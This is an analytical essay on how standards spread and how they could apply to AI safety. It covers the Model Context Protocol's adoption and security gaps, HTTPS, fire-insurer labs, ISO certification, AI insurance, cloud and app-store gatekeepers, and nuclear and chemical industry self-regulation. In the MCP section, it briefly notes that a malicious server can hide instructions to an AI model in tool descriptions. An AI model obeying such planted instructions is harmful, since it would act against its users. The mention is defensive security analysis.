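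Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. According to *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the release included the specification, tools for programmers, and ready-made "servers" (programs that offer a service to the model) for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and others. Anthropic also built support into its Claude desktop application, so anyone who wrote a server could immediately reach Claude's users, much as a university that installed TCP/IP could reach the research networks.

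In March 2025, OpenAI announced support for MCP, a protocol from Anthropic, its best-funded startup rival (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). Hugging Face's *MCP is at a Tipping Point* notes that OpenAI did this instead of building a competing standard. On 10 April, Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic's Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported that Google would support MCP in its Gemini models. Under Katz and Shapiro's model, one would expect a company with as many users as OpenAI to resist more. OpenAI probably adopted MCP because other companies had already built servers for it. OpenAI could give its users all of them with modest work, whereas a competing protocol would have started with none.

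In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as the foundation's co-founders, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers. The donation resembles McLean's release of his patents, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's main rivals adopted MCP, because they had already done so. It may give them more reason to keep using it, since Anthropic can no longer change the terms alone.

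Use of MCP has grown quickly since then. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of MCP's programming tools in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems download these tools repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to how many people use them. Request counts are a better guide. Claude handled more than 1.2 billion requests a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that requests from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, but gives no absolute number.

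Both American and Chinese developers have adopted MCP. The commentary *Ungovernable By Definition* describes how OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for AI agents in September 2026. The platforms run on different chips and under different national rules, yet all three use MCP.

### What MCP lacked in security

Anthropic first designed MCP mainly for programs on the user's own computer. As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, recount, the first version did not require servers reached over the internet to check who was connecting. The maintainers added protections in later revisions:

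| Revision | Main security change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A sign-in framework based on OAuth 2.1, a method that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password |
| June 2025 | The AI application must state which server an access token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain one meant for another |
| November 2025 | A preferred way for AI applications to identify themselves when they sign in |
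| July 2026 | The application must check which sign-in service issued a response, which closes a way of confusing it |

The March 2025 text still left sign-in optional, and a server without it could connect just as well. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working servers on the public internet, 40.55 percent of which offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers they examined appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's customer database, letting any visitor retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

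*Exposed by Design* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 91.8 percent of 414 servers lacking OAuth, but that includes servers protected by a fixed password or key. More seriously, it counted 687 tools that required no credentials and were described as able to run commands on the host computer.

Servers that do use OAuth often use it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one. A company can therefore support MCP, and even its sign-in method, without following the security rules properly. Its users may not notice, because the product still connects.

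### What a connection can carry

Requiring a safety feature as part of a connection standard raises the cost of joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that connecting costs a firm 2 and brings it a benefit of 1 for each rival already connected. The firm joins once two rivals have. If the standard also requires a safety feature that costs 1, the firm waits until three have joined, so the standard is harder to get started. Once four rivals are connected, the benefit of 4 exceeds the total cost of 3, and the firm will join even with the feature. But if it can connect without the feature, it will leave the feature out unless the feature is worth at least 1 to the firm itself.

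This is a reason to add safety requirements after a standard has spread, when firms would lose most by disconnecting. MCP's history roughly follows that order. But by then many products lack the required feature, and maintainers of a popular standard are reluctant to cut them off. In the July 2026 release notes, MCP's maintainers promise at least twelve months' notice before removing an old feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which is sensible for users but slow for a security fix.

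It may be quicker to build the feature into a platform that many firms already connect through. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compared servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that handles sign-in for its customers, with servers elsewhere. None of the 56 reachable servers on Smithery was open to everyone, compared with 7 of 20 elsewhere. The sample is small, and more careful operators may have been more likely to choose Smithery. Still, the most natural explanation is that operators kept a protection that came with the platform, which many would not have added themselves.

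A standard that makes it easy to connect also makes it easy for attackers. Sign-in does not protect users from a malicious server, which can hide instructions to the AI model in a tool's description. Sohail points out that sign-in even makes such servers harder to find, because a security scanner without an account can't read the descriptions.

A safety feature could spread this way if the other side of a connection can check for it. For example, a bank's server could refuse an AI agent that didn't show whom it was acting for and what that person had allowed it to do. Developers who wanted their agents to work with banks would then have to add this feature, wherever they were based and whatever they thought of safety standards. Web browsers put similar pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic.

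Other properties don't affect whether products connect. ISO's container standards covered strength as well as size, but a weak container with the right corners still fits the crane, and the ship's crew may learn of the weakness only when the stack collapses. Similarly, a model can use MCP equally well whether or not its developer ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. The protocol could carry a certificate showing that an outside assessor had tested the model, but for it to affect developers, the companies that run the servers would have to turn away models without one and lose the business of those models' users.

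## Gatekeepers, insurers and buyers who ask for the standard

Gatekeepers, insurers and large customers can add to S(n), the penalty for staying out of a standard, because each controls something a developer needs. A gatekeeper is a private company that others must go through to reach users, such as an app store operator or a browser maker. It can block a product or put a warning on it.

A rough estimate of the penalty is

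S = d · q · M

M is the developer's profit, q is the share of that profit that depends on parties who ask for the standard, and d is the chance that they notice when a developer doesn't follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 10, q is 40 percent and d is 75 percent. Then S is 3, which in the earlier example of five developers lowered the tipping point from four adopters to one. If checks are lax and d is only 25 percent, S falls to 1, and three developers would have to commit before the rest followed.

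The share q tends to rise as more developers adopt. A hospital that insists on a standard only one developer meets has to accept that developer's price, but insisting costs little once four out of five developers meet it. Private penalties are therefore weakest when few developers have adopted the standard, which is when they are most needed.

### How encrypted web traffic became normal

Plain HTTP sends web pages unencrypted, so anyone on the network between the website and the reader can read or change them. HTTPS encrypts the connection and lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right site, using a digital certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that 55 to 70 percent of page loads still used plain HTTP in 2015.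 By then governments were using unencrypted traffic for mass surveillance, and some internet providers were inserting advertisements into other people's pages.

Visitors bore most of the harm and usually couldn't see it, while the site's owner had to pay to prevent it. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate for one domain, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study found that they had configured only 45 percent of certificates correctly. Owners also worried about side effects. The news site CNET feared slower pages, a lower search ranking and lower advertising prices, although Justia (2017) reports that it saw improvements in all three after switching.

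Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed most of the cost. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server can request, install and renew them automatically. It grew out of two projects, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The projects merged in 2013 under a new non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Automation keeps the service cheap to run. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or about two cents for each of the 155 million domain names its certificates covered by January 2019.

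Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust. ISRG considered buying a trusted authority's key for an estimated $1 million to $8 million, but IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed to vouch for it. Existing browsers therefore accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the start, and a site could switch without waiting for anyone else. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 scheme for free authentication that required both browsers and servers to change. No major browser supported it, so almost no servers used it.

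Hosting companies were responsible for much of the remaining spread of HTTPS. About 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many of their customers got HTTPS without doing anything. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 websites that stayed popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, and about 30,000 of the sites ended up with Let's Encrypt certificates.

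Meanwhile, browser makers put more pressure on sites to leave HTTP. In September 2016 Google announced that Chrome would eventually mark every HTTP page as "not secure". According to VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July* (2018), Chrome began in January 2017 with HTTP pages that collected passwords or credit card numbers, and in October 2017 added those on which visitors entered any data. The label reached all HTTP pages in July 2018. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) describes the label as a way to motivate site owners as well as inform visitors.

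The table combines figures that eWeek, Google (2016) and EFF (2017) published at the time with later ones, including those in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The measurements differ, so only the overall trend is reliable.

| Date | Share of page loads or traffic over HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | About 39.5% | eWeek |
| August 2016 | About 46% | eWeek |
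| November 2016 | More than half (Chrome on desktop) | Google |
| December 2017 | 66% | EFF |
| July 2018 | 76% (Chrome on Android), 85% (ChromeOS) | Google |
| 2019 | 72–95% (Chrome) | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | 95–99% (Chrome) | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2025 | 97% to over 99% (Chrome, public sites only) | Thompson and colleagues |

The figure for Firefox is lower. ISRG (2025) reports that the worldwide share among Firefox users rose from below 30 percent to around 80 percent in about five years and has stayed there since.

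Free certificates can't explain why the largest sites adopted HTTPS. Until shortly before Aas and colleagues published, none of the 100 most popular sites used Let's Encrypt, and only 3.6 percent of encrypted connections by users of Firefox's test version relied on its certificates. Yet Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), found that the share of 100 top sites outside Google using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 percent in the year to February 2017. They credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms with the growth among small sites, but attribute the rise among large ones to public demand and to new features that browsers reserved for HTTPS sites. Reserving a feature works much like a penalty, since sites without HTTPS can't use it.

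The warnings probably helped too. When Google announced them, 37 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up by about two a month since February 2016. A year later, according to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*, the number was 71, up by nearly three a month. The warnings may explain some of the faster pace, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much. Other influences clearly mattered. In February 2017 HTTPS carried only 36 percent of page loads in Chrome on Windows in Japan, compared with 63 percent in the United States, although site owners in both countries could get the same free certificates. Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap. 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) found that American federal sites had overtaken private ones after the White House ordered federal sites to switch, so the order worked faster than the private incentives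 did.

Progress slowed after 2020. Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, found that many of the remaining sites used HTTP only for an instant, to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page, so nobody saw the label. Many owners could have switched easily but hadn't thought about it. In October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Early data in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) suggest that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such request in a given week.

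Google could do this without annoying users too often because few HTTP sites were left. If it had asked for permission in 2015, when most page loads were unencrypted, it would have annoyed its users constantly and might have lost many of them to other browsers. A penalty also hurts the gatekeeper, but less so as the standard spreads.

Google has even more power over the certificate authorities, whose product is worth little if Chrome rejects it. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* sets a deadline of 15 March 2027 for retiring one type of key that the authorities use. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone visiting a site whose certificate depends on such a key.

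An AI safety standard would lack some of these advantages. Chrome checks every connection automatically, but a gatekeeper can't check a developer's safety tests that way. Switching to HTTPS also didn't put a website behind competitors that stayed unencrypted. And the certificate guarantees little, since Let's Encrypt confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. A fraudster can therefore get one for a fake bank's website.

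### The mark that fire insurers paid for

Electric lighting was new and dangerous when Chicago held its World's Fair in 1893. Local fire insurers hired an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring. The next year he used insurers' money to open a small laboratory that tested electrical goods for fire risk. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote standards, tested products against them and sent inspectors into factories to check that later batches matched the sample it had tested. Manufacturers could put UL's label on goods that passed.

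No general federal law in the United States requires the UL mark on household goods. But insurers favoured buildings with approved equipment, electrical inspectors looked for the label, and shops became reluctant to stock goods without it. Many local codes later began to require tested equipment, so the mark now has some legal backing.

Fire insurers had an unusually good reason to pay for this testing. A badly made lamp can burn down the neighbour's house as well as the owner's. The lamp maker could ignore the neighbour's loss, but an insurer that covered the whole street had to pay for both houses. Insurers could also share one laboratory, which was cheaper than each testing the same lamp and gave manufacturers a single standard to meet.

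The nearest counterpart in AI is probably an insurer that covers thousands of companies against cyberattacks. It would lose money if a new model made attacks easier, wherever the attackers got the model. But the model's developer is usually not a customer of the insurer, so the insurer can't raise the developer's premium. It would have to press its policyholders to buy only from developers that meet a standard, which wouldn't stop attackers from using models from other developers.

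### What certified factories did

A management standard specifies how an organisation should run itself. ISO 14001, published in 1996, requires a company to set an environmental policy and targets, assign responsibility for them, train staff, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It doesn't set pollution limits. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) called it the dominant standard of its kind, one of a series that also covers auditing, labelling and the measurement of environmental performance.

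In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to certify their plants within about three or four years. A company that made, say, brake parts mostly for Ford would have lost nearly all its business by refusing, far more than the certificate cost. The number of certificates worldwide grew from about 14,000 at the end of 1999 to about 50,000 three years later. The carmakers' demand explains only part of that growth, since Japan had more certificates than any other country.

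In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. They studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. ISO 14001's monitoring and sanctions are weak (the "weak swords" of the title), so a plant might have been able to get the certificate and carry on as before. In another paper from the same year, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities and concluded that the certified ones obeyed the Clean Air Act better than they would have without the certificate.

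Cleaner companies may be more willing to seek certification, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, for example by adjusting for each plant's earlier compliance, but such statistical corrections are never complete. Other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results, and a survey of American certificate holders found that plants implemented the standard very differently.

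A more important caveat for AI is that an air pollution law already applied to every plant in these two studies. Regulators could demand emissions data and fine offenders, so better management helped plants avoid trouble with them. The studies therefore support a certificate as a supplement to law, but provide much less evidence about what it would do alone.

### The certificate that AI buyers ask for

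ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. The organisation has to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and decide how to deal with them. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as the quality of training data and the information that users receive, and the organisation must justify any that it leaves out. An outside auditor then checks these arrangements and returns every year during the certificate's three-year life.

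Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Google has one for AI services it sells through its cloud business, and Microsoft and Amazon have certificates for some of their AI products. Each certificate covers a stated scope, so one for a cloud service might not cover the research group that trains the next model.

These companies have an ordinary commercial reason to certify. Large customers send suppliers long questionnaires about security and risk, and a certificate lets suppliers answer many of the questions at once. If a bank won't buy from an uncertified supplier, the certificate may pay for itself with one contract. A few hundred thousand dollars for an audit would be trivial for a frontier developer, so even a small q makes certification worthwhile.

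The low cost also limits what we can infer from the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The standard doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities a developer must test for, or what result should stop a release. Two certified developers could follow the procedures honestly, and one could still release a model that the other would hold back. A certificate shows that, at the time of the audit, an auditor found a working process for managing AI risks within the certificate's scope.

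Buyers could ask for more, such as a certificate that an outside assessor had tested whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. But a bank mainly wants to know whether the model will leak its customers' data or give them wrong advice. A biological attack would harm the bank only as it would harm everyone else, so the bank has little reason to pay more to prevent one. Pressure from buyers is likely to produce good standards for reliability and data protection long before it produces any for catastrophic risks. Governments are a partial exception, because they buy a lot of software and would have to deal with a catastrophe.

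### When insurance would make developers safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, making insured companies safer than uninsured ones. He calls this a net regulatory effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though he states that it did not fund the research.

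Trout argues that insurance can only help if something is already making companies too careless. The causes he lists include racing, overconfidence, too few assets to pay for the harm, and the hope of a government bailout. He finds several of these problems among frontier developers, and adds that each developer underinvests in safety research because rivals can use the results.

The other step depends on the insurer, which can charge safer companies less, make companies pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse cover to those that ignore a safety code, or fund safety research. But critics of the idea have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. According to Trout, the outcome depends on the type of risk, the type of company, the type of insurer and how much insurers compete.

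An invented example shows why these conditions matter. A developer with assets of 100 has a 1 percent chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 10, but the developer can lose at most 100, so its own expected loss is only 1. A safeguard that costs 3 and halves the risk would save society 5 but the developer only 0.5, so the developer doesn't install it. Now suppose the developer has to insure the full 1,000. If the insurer can check the safeguard, installing it lowers the premium from 10 to 5, which is more than the safeguard costs. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays at 10, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. A policy that pays out at most 100 doesn't help either, because the safeguard would then lower the premium by only 0.5.

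The example also shows why developers are unlikely to buy such insurance voluntarily. Full cover costs 10 and protects the developer from an expected loss of 1. Trout reaches the same conclusion and proposes that governments require the insurance, but only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers. His mandate would encourage these developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together, as American nuclear operators have done. It would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure. Insurance could therefore create a strong S(n) for catastrophic risks, but the version Trout thinks would work best depends on a state mandate.

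Trout sees less room for improvement in small risks and in harm to a product's own users, which customers and liability already discourage. Yet private insurers find these risks easiest to cover, because losses are frequent enough to price. Specialist insurers, including Trout's employer, already sell policies for AI products, which they assess before offering cover. Ordinary insurers have been more cautious. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies.

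An insurance exclusion can encourage a standard only indirectly. It leaves a business that uses AI to pay for the damage, and the business may then ask its supplier for a certificate or a promise to cover losses. This could increase buyers' demand for standards, but mostly for standards that cover harms over which a customer or a customer's client would sue.

### What cloud, chip and app-store companies could refuse

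Frontier developers depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out much of the computing power. Any of them could write a safety standard into its contracts. They already forbid some uses of their services, so a clause requiring, for example, outside tests before each large training run would have some precedent.

Gatekeepers have refused service in this way before. In January 2021 Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. All three said Parler was failing to remove posts that incited violence. Parler was offline for about a month, and Apple readmitted the app that spring after Parler changed how it moderated content. The combined refusal was very effective, but Parler was a small company with few alternatives, and the three companies were under strong public pressure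 to act after the attack on the US Capitol.

A frontier developer has more alternatives. If one cloud company turns it away and another accepts it, the only penalty is the cost of moving. Suppose that penalty is 0.5 and the penalty for losing all access to computing is 10. If three of four suppliers enforce the standard, the penalty is still 0.5, and it rises to 10 only when the fourth joins them. The fourth also has the most to gain by refusing, because it would get the business that the others turned away. Google, Meta and xAI have large data centres of their own, and Chinese developers can use Chinese chips and clouds.

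A supplier would also have to find out whether its customer complies. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, it doesn't normally see what the buyer runs on it. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which may reveal a large training run, but it can't tell from this how carefully the customer tested the finished model.

App stores have less influence over frontier models than over social networks. Apple and Google decide which apps most people can install on their phones, but an AI developer can still reach phone users through a web browser, and businesses connect to its models directly. Phone makers might use their power better by reserving features for products that meet a standard, as browsers did to promote HTTPS. They could let AI agents read messages or make payments only if the agents meet a safety standard. This could work well for rules about what an agent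 may do on a phone, because the phone can enforce them. It would not affect a model that the developer uses only internally.

Open-weight models are even harder to control this way, because a cloud company that refuses to host one can't stop people from running it on their own machines.

### Gatekeepers that own part of the developer

Several of these gatekeepers profit from the companies they would have to discipline. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also develops its own frontier models, designs chips for them, rents out computing power and runs an app store.

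A cloud company loses more by cutting off a developer if it owns part of that developer. Suppose it earns 2 from the developer's business and owns a quarter of the developer. If cutting the developer off would reduce the developer's value by 20, the cloud company would lose 2 in sales and 5 on its shares. Without the shares, it would lose only 2. The developer knows this, so it has good reason to doubt a threat to cut it off.

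An investor has some reason to want safety. It would bear a quarter of the developer's losses from an accident, and it may have access to information that an ordinary supplier lacks. But its interest is roughly the same as the developer's. It suffers when the developer loses money or customers, and it can ignore the same harm to outsiders. An investor may therefore correct the developer's carelessness or overconfidence, but it won't add much to S(n) for harms to other people.

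The HTTPS case shows that a gatekeeper with a conflict of interest can still spread a standard. Google owned 20 of the 100 most popular websites that Felt and colleagues examined, and all 20 already supported HTTPS. Google could therefore penalise unencrypted sites with little harm to its own, and a safer web was good for its business. Let's Encrypt's early sponsors also had commercial interests in the web, and IdenTrust, which sold certificates, helped Let's Encrypt even though Let's Encrypt was about to give them away.

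A cloud company might similarly enforce an AI safety standard that its own developer already meets, especially if a competitor's developer does not. This could get the standard started, which is the hardest stage. But the cloud company would have little reason to demand more than its own developer does, and the developers it turned away would suspect it of writing the standard to harm them.

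## Rivals who inspect one another

Rival companies often understand each other's safety problems better than insurers or customers, because they run similar equipment. When an accident at one would hurt them all, they also have a reason to act on what they know. The American nuclear and chemical industries each set up a safety programme for this reason after a famous disaster. Nuclear operators sent inspectors into one another's plants, while chemical companies graded themselves.

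### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lessons never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says the staff also routinely handled small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them.

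The accident endangered every company that owned a reactor, since frightened voters and regulators might close well-run reactors along with badly run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. The Price-Anderson Act also required all reactor operators to contribute if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered. Devanney, a critic of the nuclear regulator, argues in the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* that this shared liability was the industry's main motive for policing itself. But in 1979 an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so the fear of losing its own plants was probably stronger.

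Later in 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs or builds commercial nuclear plants in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007 INPO had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million, or less than $800,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. Most of the money came from dues. About a third of its technical staff were on loan from utilities, typically for 18 to 24 months.

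INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection takes five to six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The team combines INPO's staff with engineers and managers from other utilities. They go through the plant's records, watch crews in the control room and on maintenance jobs, and interview staff. They compare what they find with objectives that INPO and the industry write together, which often go beyond the law. The plant gets a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO later checks that it has fixed the problems. A visiting maintenance manager can quickly recognise a badly run workshop, and may take home ideas for his own plant.

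INPO and its members keep the reports confidential, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. But at a closed meeting every year, INPO's president shows the chief executives how each company's plants have scored. An executive with a poor rating has to sit among peers whose plants could be put at risk by his own.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, also reads the reports with its members' permission, and plants with better ratings pay lower premiums. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. INPO can suspend the company as a last resort, though by 2007 it had never needed to. A suspended company would struggle to get insurance.

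INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years with little effect. Early in 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment of its recovery plan, and the company's two top executives soon left. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Private criticism from other companies seems to have worked much better when the plant's owner knew what the regulator could do.

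### How much INPO achieved

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns at all. Workers' collective radiation dose and industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and they measure routine operation rather than the chance of a meltdown, since meltdowns are too rare to count.

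INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and utilities gained experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1979. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's lobbying organisation, NEI, credits part of the later gains to INPO, alongside the utilities' own culture and the NRC. There is also no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when an industry has few firms, nearly all of them usually join such a programme at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes.

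Rees judged INPO highly successful, and it probably did help a great deal, especially by making sure that plants learned of faults found at other plants. But much of what it asked for was also profitable. A reactor that runs at 91 percent of its maximum output instead of 63 percent sells 44 percent more electricity. The private gain P in the adoption condition was therefore large, so the industry's record is weaker evidence about whether peer inspection could get companies to accept a large and lasting loss.

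Peer inspectors also miss things. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed the damage in time.

In 1979 most utilities were regulated monopolies and could not take each other's customers. Some have competed since, and INPO reported in 2007 that its members still shared safety information. New companies may be harder to include. INPO's Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO had had little contact with some of the new reactor developers, many of which were working on very small reactors.

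After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would have to come on top of strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Oil & Gas Journal listed several reasons why the model would fit oil less well: the industry had more companies, their rigs moved around, there could be more than one right way to drill a well, and companies would worry about exposing trade secrets and breaking competition law. In 2011 the oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside its main lobbying association. INPO, by contrast, does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, because it believes this would damage its credibility.

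### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. *Voluntary Codes* (Webb, 2004) quotes the head of the Canadian chemical association, who warned that if a paint company made a mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush". Jennifer Nash compared American trade associations' environmental codes and found that they had emerged only in industries the public considered dangerous or untrustworthy.

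The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to join. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers' use of chemicals and relations with neighbours. The codes set out what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could choose how much and by what means. King and Lenox note that a programme to use less office paper might have satisfied this requirement.

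Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

A company could therefore join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists such free riding among the main challenges to self-regulation.

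King and Lenox tested whether members improved. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

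Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members did. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but it was non-members whose progress sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn activists' and regulators' attention to the companies outside it.

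Their evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. Members may just have reported their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. It is safer to conclude that they found no sign of the programme speeding up its members' progress.

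Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for differences between companies that join and those that don't by using the fact that all of a company's plants join together. If local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing has changed there. The researchers could use such cases to estimate the effect of membership on a plant separately from the plant's own reasons for joining.

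An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants and found no reduction in pollution per employee, with a likely range from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The final version, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant's pollution was falling by 4 percent a year. The size of the effect depends on the sample and method, but neither version found that membership made plants cleaner.

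The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent, using one method, and 0.66 using another. Even the smaller reduction would be a success for a programme without sanctions.

Both results make sense if companies put their effort where they had most to lose. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and makes the news. Routine emissions mostly harm people who live downwind, few of whom can tell which plant is responsible. The codes may therefore have helped managers do what was already in the company's interest and changed little else.

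### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association was under pressure to reform the programme, because performance had levelled off in some areas and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. The law had also come to require much of what the programme did. According to Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care had gone beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent still did. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association answered Lenox's criticism by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 every member had to have an outside auditor certify that system.

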